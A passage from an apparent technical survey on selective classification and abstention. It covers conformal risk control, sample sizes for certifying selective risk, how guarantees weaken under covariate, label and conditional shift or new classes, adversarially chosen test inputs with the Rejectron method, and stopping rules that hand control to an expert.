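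Conformal risk control can fail badly when the loss can rise as the threshold increases. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives the original counterexample, which has many bad thresholds and one safe one at the end of the list. At each bad threshold, every example has a loss of 1 with probability p, independently of the other thresholds. The rule picks the first threshold whose average loss on the n held-out examples is low enough, and a bad one is more likely to pass by chance when there are more of them. Let p = 0.2, α = 0.1 and n = 50. A bad threshold passes if it has at most four errors, which happens with probability 0.0185. With 10 bad thresholds, the expected loss is 0.2 × (1 − 0.9815^10) = 0.034, well below the target α. With 100, it is 0.169, which exceeds the target.

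Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, prove that with N thresholds and n examples, the expected loss exceeds α by at most order √(log N / n), and that no smaller order is possible for this rule. With 100 thresholds, their bound on the excess is 0.056 for 1,000 examples, 0.018 for 10,000 and 0.0056 for 100,000. For selective risk, the excess must also be divided by the coverage, because the loss is averaged over all inputs. At 50% coverage, 10,000 examples leave an excess of up to 3.6 percentage points, so the bound is too loose for a target of 1%.

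*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* instead measures how much the chosen threshold changes when one example is left out. If the confidence score ranks inputs well, the error rate crosses the target once and the threshold hardly moves. If the error rate stays close to the target over a wide range of thresholds, a single example can move the threshold a long way. The excess loss is at most

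2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[J] / (n + 1),

where J is the largest number of places in the confidence ranking that the threshold moves. The paper's result for selective accuracy adds this excess directly to the target error rate, without dividing by coverage. At 60% coverage, an excess of 0.006 in the loss allows an excess of 0.01 in selective risk.

In an ImageNet test with 1,000 held-out images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated excess was 0.006. This estimate comes from resampling the held-out data, a method that has not been proven valid here. Plain conformal risk control gave an accuracy slightly below 90%, and the corrected version slightly above. Learn then Test was more cautious, as expected, because its guarantee holds for nearly every sample. Its results also varied more between samples.

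Low coverage makes certification harder for every method, because rejected examples contain no information about the error rate on accepted ones. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, certify selective risk and a minimum coverage together. They assign each example the value 1 − α if the classifier accepts it and is wrong, −α if the classifier accepts it and is right, and 0 if the classifier rejects it. Selective risk is at most α exactly when the average of these values is at most 0.

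If a bound uses only the range of the values, the uncertainty in selective risk grows like 1/coverage. At low coverage, most values are 0, so their variance is small. Yu and Liu use the variance to reduce this growth to 1/√coverage. If coverage falls from 40% to 10%, the uncertainty doubles instead of quadrupling. If no threshold meets both requirements, the procedure returns "infeasible". In a test on labelling the regions of photographs, the procedure certified coverage 22 percentage points higher than a range-based method. On a second dataset, the range-based method was better.

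*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) also uses two thresholds, one for accepting an input and one for the size of the label set it then returns.

### When a certificate is available

A valid method can fail to certify a good classifier if the sample is too small. Even with zero errors among n accepted examples, certifying a risk of at most α with confidence 1 − δ requires (1 − α)^n ≤ δ. For δ = 0.05, n must be at least 29 for a target of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

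Real classifiers make errors, so they need more held-out labels than an error-free classifier would. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate in advance the probability of getting a certificate. For n accepted examples, let e* be the largest number of errors at which the exact binomial test still certifies the target. If the true selective risk is r, the probability of a certificate is the probability that n answers with error rate r contain at most e* errors.

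Their main example has a target risk of 10%, δ = 0.05 and a true risk of 5%. With 179 accepted examples, the test allows up to 11 errors, and a classifier with a true risk of 5% stays within this limit just over 80% of the time. An operator who wants a separate certificate for each of several groups, such as different tools or patient subgroups, has to divide δ among them. The table shows how many accepted examples each group needs for an 80% chance of a certificate:

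| Groups | True risk | Accepted examples needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Certifying fifty groups instead of one takes only 2.5 times as many examples per group, although the total rises from 179 to 22,500. The gap between the true risk and the target matters much more. The number of examples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of this gap, so it rises about thirtyfold when the true risk goes from 5% to 9% and the gap shrinks from five percentage points to one.

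Merging small groups can yield more certificates. In Priye and colleagues' simulations, an algorithm given the true error rates found groupings that raised certified coverage by an average of 15.7 percentage points over groups with roughly equal numbers of accepted examples. When the algorithm had to estimate the error rates, the gain fell to 0.5 points because it selected groupings that looked good by chance. Using separate data to propose groupings and to choose among them raised the gain to 6 points. Much of this gain came from trying several groupings, and random ones did nearly as well as carefully constructed ones.

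After a merge, the certificate covers the combined group, not each original group, so an operator who wants a guarantee for a named group cannot merge it with easier ones. On a dataset of requests to conversational agents, Priye and colleagues allowed merges only within the same kind of request, and coverage fell by 17 to 25 percentage points.

A larger sample cannot make up for a weak classifier either. When Priye and colleagues tested whether an older language model, Qwen2.5-14B, could choose the right software tool, they could certify all of its traffic at a target precision of 70% but almost none at 90%. All these figures assume that new inputs follow the same distribution as the held-out ones. Priye and colleagues' experiments with shifted data show that certificates can fail when the distributions differ.

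### Classes that an average can hide

A classifier can have a certified error rate over all accepted inputs and still do badly on a small class. To prevent this, *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* limits the error for each of two classes separately. The method learns one region per class, and each region may miss at most a set share of its class's inputs, α₀ for class 0 and α₁ for class 1. An input in only one region gets that region's label, and the classifier rejects inputs in both. The method aims to make the overlap as small as possible within these limits.

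The paper proves that learning from n examples can raise the rejection rate above the lowest possible rate by an amount of order √(V/n), where V is the VC dimension of the family of regions. In general, no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The learned regions may also slightly exceed their error limits, by an amount that depends on the number of examples of each class, so a rare class has a looser limit even if the total sample is large.

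Requiring errors strictly below the limits can greatly increase rejections. The paper constructs a case where a classifier that exactly meets both limits rejects nothing, but any classifier in the family with errors below them must reject every input. Randomizing the classifier can avoid this. Suppose the limit is 5% and the learned region may miss up to 6%. The classifier uses the learned region with probability 5/6 and otherwise treats every input as a possible member of the class, which cannot miss any. The average error is then at most 5/6 × 6% = 5%, but the classifier rejects more inputs than it would using the learned region alone.

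These limits count errors as a share of all inputs in a class, including rejected ones. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, and the limit on missed cases is 5%. The classifier could send 900 of them to a specialist, correctly diagnose 50 and tell the other 50 that they are healthy. It would meet the limit, although it would be wrong about half of the sick patients it gives an answer for. The limits also do not stop a classifier from rejecting one group far more often than another. Rabanser and Papernot warn that this can widen disparities, and that institutions could use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people they would rather not serve.

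To limit the error among accepted patients who have the disease, the operator needs a separate certificate based on accepted held-out patients who have it. The sample size in the zero-errors bound is then the number of those patients. With 100 of them, no errors and δ = 0.05, the bound is 3%. If the operator wants ten such certificates to hold at once and divides δ equally among them, the bound rises to 5.2%.

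## How distribution shift weakens each guarantee

Certificates assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out examples, but the distribution often differs in deployment. How much of a guarantee still holds depends on what changed. Under covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs change, but the label probabilities for each input stay the same. Under label shift, the frequencies of the classes change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Under conditional shift, the label probabilities for a given input change. Inputs can also come from a new class.

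### When only the inputs' frequencies change

A pure region stays pure under covariate shift, because purity is defined at each point and the posteriors do not change. The purity theorem still applies, provided its bound on the score error holds for the inputs that now occur. The agreement strategy also keeps its zero error rate.

Coverage and selective risk do change. With c = 0.25, the digit machine accepts types A and B, with a coverage of 70% and a selective risk of 10.9%. If a new office's scans are 5% type A, 45% type B, 30% type C and 20% type D, coverage falls to 50% and selective risk rises to (0.05 × 0.04 + 0.45 × 0.20) / 0.50 = 18.4%. Selective risk cannot exceed 25% for any mix of scans, because every accepted scan has a top posterior of at least 0.75.

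The drop in coverage is also bounded. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* shows that the rejection rate rises by at most the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions. For the scans, this distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the four shares, or 0.35. The rejection rate could therefore have risen from 30% to at most 65%, and it rose to 50%.

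Distribution shift weakens average guarantees more. Let W be the largest value of the density ratio w(x), which is how many times as common the input x is now as in the old data. An error that affected a share s of the old inputs can affect up to W·s of the new ones. With a mean score error of 0.01 and a cut-off of e = 0.1, at most 20% of the old inputs were accepted with a non-Bayes label. If W = 5, this limit rises to 100% and is useless. The limit based on a root-mean-square error of 0.01 rises from 4% to 20%, so it is still somewhat useful.

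For a certificate, the coverage matters as well:

new selective risk ≤ W × old selective risk × old coverage / new coverage.

Here W only needs to bound how much more common the accepted inputs become. If a classifier has a certified risk of 1%, W is 5 and coverage falls from 60% to 30%, the risk after the shift can be as high as 10%. This happens if all the errors are on inputs that became five times more common.

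### Reweighting the held-out labels

An operator who knows the density ratio w(x) can do better than this worst case. Multiplying the loss on each held-out example by w(x) and averaging gives an estimate of the average loss on the new inputs. Aldirawi and colleagues use this weighting to extend conformal risk control, and Bai and Jin extend their method for accepting individual inputs to handle covariate shift.

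Rejection sampling is a simple alternative. The operator keeps each held-out example with probability w(x)/W. The remaining examples follow the new distribution, so the usual binomial test applies. But on average, only 1/W of the examples remain. Suppose a classifier made no errors on 1,000 accepted examples, which gives an error bound of 0.3% at 95% confidence. With W = 5 and unchanged coverage, about 200 accepted examples remain and the bound rises to 1.5%.

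For an error-free sample, reweighting gives no better bound than multiplying the old one by five. Reweighting helps when the sample contains errors, because it accounts for how common each error is after the shift, whereas multiplying by five assumes that every error lies where the ratio is largest.

The density ratio is usually unknown. It can be estimated by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and converting its scores into odds, but the certificate then depends on that classifier's accuracy. For inputs as complex as images, this again requires estimating a function accurately at every point. If some new inputs have zero density under the old distribution, the ratio is infinite there and no weighting of old examples can represent them.

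Another option is to set a separate threshold for each known condition, such as day and night. This needs no density ratio, but such guarantees become uninformative for conditions with few labelled examples, according to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of object detection with laser sensors.

### When class frequencies change

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives two examples of label shift. An epidemic makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms, and the mix of animal species at a site changes with the season. Unlike covariate shift, label shift changes the posteriors, so a pure region can become impure.

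Let π_k be the old frequency of class k and π′_k the new one. Because the inputs within each class look the same as before, Bayes' rule gives

new η_k(x) = η_k(x) · π′_k/π_k, divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes.

Suppose half of a clinic's patients with a cough have flu in winter, but only 10% do in summer. Symptoms that gave a flu posterior of 0.9 in winter give weights of 0.9 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.18 for flu and 0.1 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.18 for no flu in summer, so the posterior falls to 0.5.

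With c = 0.25, Chow's rule changes its decision for many patients:

| Winter posterior of flu | Decision in winter | Summer posterior of flu | Correct decision in summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | reject | 0.10 | no flu |
| 0.70 | reject | 0.21 | no flu |
| 0.80 | flu | 0.31 | reject |
| 0.90 | flu | 0.50 | reject |
| 0.97 | flu | 0.78 | flu |

The range of winter scores to reject moves from 0.25–0.75 to 0.75–0.964, so the old and new ranges share only the endpoint 0.75. A classifier that keeps its winter threshold diagnoses flu in every patient with a winter score between 0.75 and 0.9, although each of these patients is now more likely not to have flu.

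A high enough threshold protects against this. Let ρ be the largest value of π′_k/π_k across the classes divided by the smallest, which is 1.8/0.2 = 9 for the clinic. A label keeps the highest posterior after the shift if its old posterior was above ρ/(1 + ρ), or 0.9 here. The accepted region therefore stays pure if the scores are exact and c is below 1/(1 + ρ). The observed labels can still disagree with the predictions much more often than before. At c = 0.05, a patient whose flu posterior was at the threshold of 0.95 now has a flu posterior of 0.68.

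Adjusting the scores requires the new class frequencies and accurate old posteriors. Saerens and colleagues (2002) estimate the frequencies from unlabelled inputs by adjusting the posteriors with the current guess of the frequencies, averaging them over the new inputs to get a better guess, and repeating. Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018), in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, applied this method before deciding what to reject. It tended to improve several existing rejection rules, but not the rule that searches a labelled validation set for a separate threshold for each class. Those thresholds fit the old class frequencies, so adjusting the scores afterwards does not correct them.

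The adjustment also magnifies score errors. Near the new threshold of 0.964, an error of 0.01 in the winter posterior becomes an error of about 0.054 in the summer posterior. An operator who adjusts the scores must therefore increase the margin that guarantees purity.

Priye and colleagues tested certified thresholds under label shift on a dataset of requests to conversational agents, with a target precision of 90% (a selective risk of at most 10%). They raised the share of out-of-scope requests, which match nothing the agent can do, from 6.25% of the evaluation pool to 30%. They used five trained models and 30 random splits of the data for each.

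Precision fell to 75.3% with the old thresholds. Out-of-scope requests had become 4.8 times as common, so the worst-case formula gives a maximum error rate of 48% at unchanged coverage, about twice the observed rate. Rejection sampling with the true class frequencies restored precision to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. With ratios estimated by a classifier, coverage was 68.7%, but precision was 86.7%, below the target. The precision figures exclude runs in which the system rejected every request.

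### When the label rule changes

Suppose the digit machine moves to a country where people write a 1 with a long upstroke, so that a shape that meant 7 at home now means 1. The same scans can still arrive equally often in both countries. Every score and every statistic of the unlabelled data is then the same, and the density ratio is 1 everywhere, so reweighting changes nothing.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that a classifier may need labels from the new distribution to keep its prediction sets small. These sets of plausible labels must contain the true label with a chosen probability for every class. They construct two worlds with the same labelled source data and the same distribution of new inputs. In one, a certain class occurs only in input region B, and in the other it also occurs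 in region A. A rule that sees no new labels must behave the same way in both worlds. To reach the chosen probability for that class in the second world, it must often include the label in region A, which makes its sets needlessly large in the first.

The result holds for randomised rules and for any amount of unlabelled data. By the same argument, a classifier with a reject option that is guaranteed to be safe in both countries must reject the scans whose correct label might have changed.

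An assumption that links the old and new distributions, such as covariate shift or label shift, removes the problem by ruling out some of the possible new distributions. A weaker assumption is that no posterior moves by more than some amount t. With exact scores, the region that Chow's rule accepts at rejection cost c then stays pure if t is below 1/2 − c, because the predicted label's posterior stays above 1/2. At c = 0.25, any t below 0.25 is small enough. The selective risk rises by at most t. But we can't tell from unlabelled data whether t is small.

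The remaining option is to collect new labels. Han and colleagues' procedure needs a minimum number per class before it can exclude a label from any set. For a 90% guarantee in each class with 95% confidence overall, the minimum is 46 labels per class with three classes and 79 with a hundred. Getting 46 labels for a class that makes up 1% of the inputs would require labeling about 4,600 randomly chosen inputs. To bring each class's threshold within a tolerance τ of the ideal one, the number of labels per class must grow like (log K)/τ², where K is the number of classes, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many labels. No procedure that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

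Priye and colleagues also simulated conditional shift by turning a share of the confident correct answers into errors. At a severity of 5%, recertifying on fresh labels brought precision to 91.3% at 51.7% coverage, roughly half the original. At 10%, no run could certify any threshold, so the system rejected everything. This is expected with a 90% target, because if a tenth of the confident correct answers become wrong, even a previously perfect classifier errs 10% of the time. Recertifying on fresh labels can detect these errors, but it cannot fix a score that no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

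### When new classes appear

The digit machine should reject a letter T, because none of its three labels is right. But the training loss makes the rejection class score highest where the top posterior is below 1 − c, which happens when an input resembles two or more known classes. A new input may instead strongly resemble one known class, and the machine would then label it rather than reject it.

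Suppose a network separates 1s from 7s by the length of the top stroke, z, scaled so that all training scans lie between −2 and 2. Let the log odds of 7 against 1 be 2z. At c = 0.25, the network rejects only ambiguous stroke lengths, with z between −0.55 and 0.55. A letter T has a longer top stroke than any 7, say z = 4. Its estimated posterior for 7 is 0.9997, and its margin over rejection is 0.1427, close to the maximum of 0.1429. Training never corrects this score because no training scan lies near z = 4. Adding Ts to the training data with the label "reject" would fix this case, but other unfamiliar symbols could still cause the same error.

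Every accepted input from a new class is an error, and small numbers of them matter. Suppose a classifier accepts 80% of familiar inputs with a selective risk of 2%. If 10% of inputs now come from new classes and the classifier accepts 30% of those, its selective risk rises to

(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 5.9%.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) was an early comparison of confidence scores on mixtures of familiar and shifted inputs. Liang, Peng and Sun call inputs from new classes "label-shifted", which is not the usual meaning of label shift. They mainly propose using the gap between the two largest raw scores, before the softmax, as the confidence score. They compared it with the largest softmax score, the distance to the nearest training examples and several other scores, using only existing pretrained classifiers.

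The table shows the average selective risk over all coverage levels up to 10%, where a classifier answers only its most confident inputs. The ImageNet results are for a classifier with 88.8% accuracy, and iWildCam contains wildlife photographs:

| Test data | Runner-up margin of raw scores | Largest softmax score | Distance to nearest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.16% | 3.20% | 0.99% |
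| ImageNet with corrupted copies | 0.24% | 4.52% | 1.22% |
| ImageNet with photographs of new classes | 1.04% | 13.1% | 1.18% |
| iWildCam with new locations | 1.84% | 1.38% | 8.16% |
| Amazon reviews with new reviewers | 1.83% | 1.88% | 16.1% |

When the test mixture included new classes, the softmax risk rose sharply as coverage approached zero, almost to the error rate at full coverage. Many of the classifier's most confident answers were therefore about objects it had never learned. The runner-up margin did not show this rise on ImageNet, but it had no clear advantage on the other two datasets.

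With many classes, the largest softmax score and the runner-up margin (the gap between the top two raw scores) can rank inputs very differently. Suppose one input's top raw score among 1,000 classes leads each of the others by 5, while a second input's top score leads one class by 1 and the rest by 20. The margin ranks the first input higher, but the softmax score ranks it lower, at 0.13 against 0.73, because the 999 small terms add up. Multiplying all raw scores by 4 leaves the margin's ranking unchanged but reverses the softmax ranking, since the softmax scores become almost 1 and 0.98. Recalibrating with a temperature can therefore change which inputs a softmax threshold accepts first.

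Liang and colleagues computed these curves directly on the shifted test data and left the choice of threshold to future work. Their results measure how well a score can rank inputs, but an operator who sets a threshold on familiar data has no guarantee of reaching the same risk on the mixture. They also excluded classifiers with a rejection class because there is no obvious fair way to compute the other scores for them.

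### How certified thresholds perform on shifted data

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested thresholds chosen before a shift. They fine-tuned language models that choose from a list of options and return a probability for each. The models were trained on four tasks, including classifying news and answering yes/no questions. They used Learn then Test to certify thresholds for a target risk of 10% and a failure probability of 10%. The calibration data also included two other tasks as examples of shifted data.

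They then ran the models on nine shifted datasets. Some came from new domains, such as banking requests with 77 possible intents. Others had very uneven class frequencies, new classes or reworded options. With three training runs for each model, this gives 27 tests:

| Rule for answering | Qwen3-0.6B: tests above 10% risk | Qwen3-0.6B: average risk and coverage | Qwen3-4B: tests above 10% risk | Qwen3-4B: average risk and coverage |
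|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, certified threshold | 15 | 16.0%, 43.4% | 5 | 7.7%, 55.5% |
| Conformal set with a single label | 14 | 24.5%, 53.6% | 9 | 12.1%, 73.8% |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified threshold | 5 | 6.4%, 37.9% | 3 | 4.8%, 55.8% |

The learned score combines the highest probability with its margin over the runner-up, the number of options and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Saeed and colleagues suggest that it does better because one cut-off on the highest probability does not suit both two-option and 77-option tasks. Without shift, a failure probability of 10% would allow about three failures in 27 tests. The learned score comes close to this, but nothing guarantees that it would under other shifts. The 27 tests are also not independent, because they share questions.

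A system can also avoid failures by answering almost nothing. At a target risk of 5%, the full SHIFT-JEV system had no failures, but it answered 0% of the shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one. A threshold also helps little when the confident answers are wrong. On the banking requests and a set of financial tweets, even the smaller model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

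Saeed and colleagues also removed the correct option from some questions, so that any answer was wrong. The full system rejected only 40.0% of these with the smaller model and 41.3% with the larger one. The second figure averages three training runs of 72%, 14% and 38%, so it depends heavily on chance. An explicit "none of the above" option worked better. In a test where half the requests matched none of the 15 listed intents, accuracy before fine-tuning was only four to five points lower than on familiar tasks.

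Inputs can also lose information. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model saw either 15 to 18 frames or only six, and gave a confidence with each answer. The system kept answers with a confidence of at least 0.71:

| Questions | Coverage, 15–18 frames | Errors among accepted answers | Coverage, 6 frames | Errors among accepted answers |
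|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why or how something happens | 57% | 3 of 57 | 40% | 1 of 40 |
| Order of events | 53% | 9 of 53 | 40% | 3 of 40 |
| What is visible | 81% | 6 of 81 | 81% | 11 of 81 |
| All | 63.7% | 9.4% | 53.7% | 9.3% |

Losing frames lowered coverage but hardly changed the total risk. On questions about what is visible, however, coverage stayed the same and errors rose from 6 to 11. This may be a failure that doesn't show in the average, but the counts are too small to tell whether the increase is more than chance.

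Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not track the evidence, because its median confidence stayed at 0.9 after two thirds of the frames were removed. This comparison is too strict, because a video's frames largely repeat each other. With no threshold, the error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so a well-calibrated model would have lowered its confidence only slightly. Ortiz provides better evidence of overconfidence in a separate test, which computed confidence from the model's probabilities for the five answers and showed the model frames from only the first half of each video. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but average confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

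### Distance from the training data

Rejecting inputs that lie far from the training data needs no new labels, and it would reject the letter T. It relies on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs are the ones the classifier gets wrong, which holds much better in some settings than in others. In Liang and colleagues' results, the distance score was almost as good as the runner-up margin when new classes were present, but its risk was about nine times higher on the Amazon reviews.

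Saeed and colleagues found the same problem when they added distance to their learned score. They ran 27 tests at each of three target risks (5%, 10% and 20%) and counted the failures. Adding distance raised the total from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one. Distance alone separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance. The score had learned from two example shifts that the model is likely to be wrong on distant inputs. This did not hold for an easy dataset with new classes, and the score missed knowledge questions that looked familiar but that the model got confidently wrong.

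Saeed and colleagues therefore used distance only to decide which threshold applies. An input far from every known dataset gets the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on familiar data and one on the example shifts. At a 10% target, both models had the same number of failures as when the familiar-data threshold was used for every input, and the larger model's coverage fell only from 60.4% to 60.1%. Applying the stricter threshold to every input cut the failures from 4 to 3 for the smaller model and from 6 to 2 for the larger one, whose coverage fell to 52.7%. They noticed this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

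### Noticing a shift in time

An operator can use monitoring to decide when to stop relying on an old certificate, but each monitor detects only some kinds of shift. Saeed and colleagues simulated streams of 200 familiar inputs followed by 200 shifted ones. A monitor that tracks distance from the familiar data detected new domains and new classes in 97% to 98% of streams, usually within about a dozen inputs.

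The same monitor detected changed class frequencies in at most 1% of streams, and monitors of confidence did no better, because each input still looked familiar and the model was as confident as before. A test that compares the frequencies of the predicted labels over the last 50 inputs with their usual values caught 95% of these shifts for the smaller model and 99% for the larger one, after about 36 inputs. It also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unshifted streams, respectively, although it was designed for at most 5%.

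None of these monitors can detect a change in the label rule that leaves the inputs and predictions the same. Detecting such a change requires labels, and many of them if the change is small. Priye and colleagues ran a monitor that requested labels for 5% of the traffic. When 2.5% of confident correct answers became errors, it raised an alarm within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases.

An alarm also has to lead to a useful response. Saeed and colleagues switched to the stricter threshold after each alarm. On a set of exam questions, the share of streams with a risk above 10% fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On requests with new classes, the smaller model's share rose from 20% to 38%, because the stricter threshold removed most answers without making the rest more accurate.

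They also retrained the models on each new dataset and certified a new threshold from 160 fresh labels. The larger model then answered 67.0% of the requests with new classes, with a risk of 3.5%. On the financial tweets, the new threshold accepted 5 of the smaller model's 400 answers, 2 of them wrong, and 22 of the larger model's 300, 6 of them wrong.

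## Inputs and labels chosen by an adversary

An adversary can search for inputs the classifier gets wrong, whereas natural shifts change how often inputs occur regardless of whether the classifier gets them wrong. The purity theorem gives no guarantee for inputs with large score errors. Raising the cut-off does not solve this, because the adversary can search among the inputs that still pass.

For example, if an adversary sends only the few clear scans on which the digit network swaps 1 and 7, the network's selective risk at c = 0.25 rises from 11.5% to 97%. A certificate computed from ordinary held-out scans does not apply to this case.

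In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) tried such an attack on SelectiveNet, a network that learns its own selection function. They trained it on eight lower-case letters. For each letter, they took one image that a classifier had got wrong and added 3,000 nearly identical copies of it to the test set. SelectiveNet's error rate among accepted inputs rose from 0.02% on ordinary letters to 76.78%, while its rejection rate rose only from 21% to 24%. Half of the test set consisted of ordinary letters, so the 76.78% probably covers only the copies.

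Any method that fixes its accepted region before receiving the test inputs has this weakness, unless the region contains no errors. The agreement strategy accepts a region with no errors when labels have no noise, but it can reject nearly everything.

### Rejecting after seeing the test inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues let the learner see the unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to reject. The learner has n labelled training examples, drawn independently from one distribution, and n test inputs, which can be arbitrary. One fixed rule from a known family with VC dimension V determines every label in both sets.

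Their algorithm, Rejectron, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier h that fits every training example.
2. Among all classifiers in the family that also fit every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If they disagree on at most a share τ of the test inputs, stop. Otherwise, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.

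When the family contains all intervals and all 10,000 training labels are 0, the agreement strategy rejects every unseen input. Rejectron with τ = 1% rejects a gap between neighbouring training examples only if more than 100 of the 10,000 test inputs fall into it, and answers 0 elsewhere. The true interval can lie in only one gap, so at most 100 answers are wrong. Rejectron rejects fewer than 100 gaps, and even the 100 widest gaps together contain only about 5.6% of ordinary inputs.

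The operator can carry out step 2 without checking every classifier by building an artificial dataset in which each training example has weight n + 1 and each remaining test input has weight 1 and the opposite of h's label. Misclassifying one training example then adds more to the weighted error than misclassifying all n test inputs. The classifier with the lowest weighted error therefore fits the training data and disagrees with h on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible. Finding this classifier can still be computationally hard.

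### What Rejectron guarantees

When Rejectron stops, h accepts and mislabels at most a fraction τ of the test inputs. The true rule fits the training data, so if h disagreed with it on more accepted inputs than that, step 2 would have found a classifier that disagreed with h at least as much, and Rejectron would have continued. The bound holds for every test set, even one chosen by an adversary who knows the algorithm, the training data, h and the true rule.

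The algorithm could meet this limit by rejecting everything, so Goldwasser and colleagues also bound the share of ordinary inputs it rejects. Rejectron never rejects a training input, because all the classifiers it uses agree there. Each round rejects more than a share τ of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/τ rounds and the accepted region cannot be very complicated. A simple region that contains all n training inputs is unlikely to miss many other inputs from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rejected share of ordinary inputs is at most

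((2V/τ) log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

For linear classifiers in the plane (V = 3) and δ = 0.05, the bound gives:

| Allowed error share τ | Ordinary inputs rejected, n = 10,000 | Ordinary inputs rejected, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85.8% | 1.26% |
| 5% | 17.2% | 0.25% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 0.06% |

Setting both limits equal gives a value of order √(V/n), ignoring logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do better for every family. Without an adversary, ordinary learning achieves V/n.

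The guarantee does not limit how many test inputs Rejectron rejects, because an adversary can fill the test set with inputs that no method could label safely. It also does not limit selective risk. If the adversary causes 90% of the test set to be rejected, errors on 1% of all test inputs amount to 10% of the accepted ones. The accepted region can also still contain errors, and an adversary can concentrate a later batch on them. The guarantee's bounds apply to future inputs only if these come from the same distribution as the test inputs, and the bounds are then looser.

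A variant called URejectron does not use the labels. It looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. This lets it work with more than two classes too, but it may reject more inputs than necessary. In the letter experiments, Goldwasser and colleagues simplified it to a classifier that tells training inputs from test inputs. With a suitable threshold, this classifier rejected few ordinary letters and left few errors, both for the repeated images and for a test set that mixed in capital letters.

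### Rejecting a whole test set

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) introduces a coarser choice, in which the learner accepts or rejects the whole test set. If it accepts, its error rate on the test distribution must be below a set limit. If the training and test distributions are the same, it must accept with high probability.

This definition allows the learner to reject after the slightest shift, so an adversary who changes a few inputs might make it reject a whole batch. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first methods guaranteed to accept whenever the two distributions are close in total variation distance.

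A method that rejects single inputs can also reject whole sets, by rejecting any set in which it would reject too many inputs. Conversely, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that any efficient method for whole sets can be turned into an efficient method for single inputs, if both have to work for every training distribution.

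Their proof starts from the fact that a method that rejects a test set has distinguished m training inputs from m test inputs. Replacing the training inputs with test inputs one at a time shows that the method can also distinguish single inputs slightly better than chance. Repeating this in smaller and smaller parts of the input space produces three kinds of region. If nearly all of a region's inputs come from the test distribution, the new method rejects them. If nearly all come from the training distribution, the new method can use any label there, because few test inputs fall in that region. In the remaining regions, the original method accepts, and the new one uses its classifier.

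Deciding about whole sets is therefore not computationally easier. For linear classifiers, it is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs), a problem for which researchers have long sought an efficient algorithm. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient method for linear classifiers when the learner can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the test set.

### Stopping and handing over to an expert

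A system that makes a sequence of decisions can fail long after its first doubtful step. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to systems that imitate an expert such as a driver. The learner sees the expert's states and actions in a training environment, but only the expert's states in a new environment, where the same action may have different effects.

The SeqRejectron algorithm picks a base policy that fits all the demonstrations, and a small set of other policies that also fit them and would have triggered a warning early enough on the expert's routes in the new environment. The system follows the base policy until one of the others disagrees with it, and then stops.

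If the expert's policy is deterministic and belongs to the family, the chance of stopping in the training environment shrinks like √(log |Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of policies and n is the number of recorded episodes in each environment. So does the extra cost, compared with the expert's, that the system incurs in the new environment before it stops, measured as a share of the highest possible cost of an episode. Running Rejectron separately at each step would multiply the required data by the square of the number of steps, or 10,000 for 100 steps. The bound is still loose, since with a million policies and 95% confidence, 10 million episodes in each environment limit both quantities only to about 4.6%.

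In the experiments, an expert takes over when the system stops. Goel and colleagues set the threshold for stopping on the training environment alone, aiming for handovers in at most 5% of episodes. The last column shows how much of the gap between the base policy and the expert in the new environment the handovers closed:

| Task | Change in the new environment | Episodes handed over in the training environment | Gap closed |
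|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| Crazy Climber | harder game mode | 6.2% | 98% |
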